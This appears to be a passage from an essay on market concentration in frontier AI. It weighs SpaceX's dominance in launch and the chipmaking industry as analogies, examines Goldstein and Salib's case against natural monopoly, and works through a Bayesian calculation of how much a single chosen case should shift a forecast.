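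INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of the study, adds that early leaders such as OpenAI and Google had locked up scarce computing power, data and staff. Anthropic has since overtaken both on some measures while renting computing power from SpaceX, so these assets were more available to rivals than they seemed.

Chip manufacturing may be a closer comparison to frontier AI than launch is. In the early 2000s, 26 companies could make chips of the then-advanced 130-nanometre generation, according to tmychow, but by 2020 only three could make the 7-nanometre generation. The number fell because keeping up became more expensive. SpaceX instead became dominant by making launch cheaper than its competitors could. The cost of leading in frontier AI is also rising, so the field could end up with few leaders even if no developer can undercut its rivals as SpaceX did.

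### The case against natural monopoly

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that high training costs and data from users will favour a few firms. Goldstein and Salib reply that AI lacks the structure of a natural monopoly.

Their first argument is about fast followers. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million on V3, a better model that came out less than two years later. Goldstein and Salib compare this to a railway whose tracks become half as expensive to lay every eight months, so that the first company soon faces competitors with much lower costs. DeepSeek's figure leaves out its earlier research, but Goldstein and Salib point out that GPT-4's does too.

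This is a good argument that customers will have alternatives. It is less informative about the number of leaders, because Goldstein and Salib count models six months behind the best as part of the same market. If one developer led permanently and a dozen others followed six months behind, their argument would still hold, but there would be only one frontier leader.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that fixed costs are small compared with demand. They use rough figures of $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion to run it and $13 billion in revenue. On those figures, a second developer serving half of the customers would raise the industry's total cost from $6 billion to $7 billion, or 17%. A single developer would therefore be cheaper, but the extra cost of a second would be modest, similar to the 12% estimated for a second launch provider at SpaceX's 2025 launch rate.

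The $1 billion covers only training, and leading developers spend far more than that on research. If research and training made up half of a developer's costs, a second developer would raise the industry's total costs by 50%. That is no longer a small increase, although the innovation and lower prices that competition brings might justify it.

Differences between products make competition more likely to last. Some people prefer Claude for programming and ChatGPT for mathematics, and may pay for both. Launch customers have less reason to care which rocket they use, as long as it reaches the right orbit on time. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that models have become commodities, so no developer can take the whole market. The high prices that Anthropic and OpenAI still charge suggest that the best models are not commodities.

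Goldstein and Salib leave out vertical integration to keep their analysis simple, which is the largest gap in their case for anyone comparing AI with launch. SpaceX's position depends heavily on owning both the rockets and Starlink, and Google similarly owns chips, data centres, models and the products that use them. But Goldstein and Salib note that integration can also increase competition, since Google's chips challenge Nvidia's near-monopoly.

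### How much one case should change a forecast

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much the launch case should count:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | one leader) / P(evidence | several leaders)

All the numbers in this example are invented. Before considering launch, a forecaster gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that frontier AI will end up with one dominant developer. The forecaster then finds that one firm dominates a similar industry. If AI is heading for one leader, industries like it probably tend to concentrate, so the chance of that finding is 60%. If AI is heading for several leaders, the chance is 30%. The finding is twice as likely in the first case, so it doubles the odds to 1 to 2, or a 33% chance.

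That calculation assumes the forecaster picked the industry without knowing how it had turned out. But launch attracts attention largely because SpaceX dominates it. If the forecaster chose launch for its outcome, they were certain to find a dominant firm whatever happens in AI, so finding one is not evidence about AI. The table shows how the forecast changes with the probability that the forecaster chose launch this way.

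| Chance that someone chose launch for its outcome | Factor applied to the odds | Forecast of one AI leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 33% |
| 50% | 1.23 | 24% |
| 75% | 1.09 | 21% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 20% |

In the third row, for example, the chance of the finding is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9 if AI is heading for one leader and 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.825 if it isn't. The ratio is 1.09, which raises the forecast by only about one percentage point.

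Even a case chosen fairly should count for less if AI works differently from launch. AI developers copy one another in months, for example, so the outcome in launch is a weaker guide to the outcome in AI. Lowering the 60% to 40% to allow for this would reduce the forecast from 33% to 25%.

Evidence about AI itself can move the forecast further. If frequent changes of leader are twice as likely in a market heading for several leaders as in one heading for a single leader, the changes seen since 2025 would cut the original 20% to 11%. A factor of two may be too strong, because digital platforms also went through years of rivalry before one or two firms won.

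A wider set of cases would help a forecaster more than a closer study of launch. Web search ended up with one dominant firm and advanced chipmaking with a handful, while airlines looked like natural monopolies but were not. But tmychow chose search and chipmaking to argue for consolidation, and Goldstein and Salib chose airlines to argue against it. A forecaster would do better to list capital-intensive industries before looking up how many leaders each ended up with.
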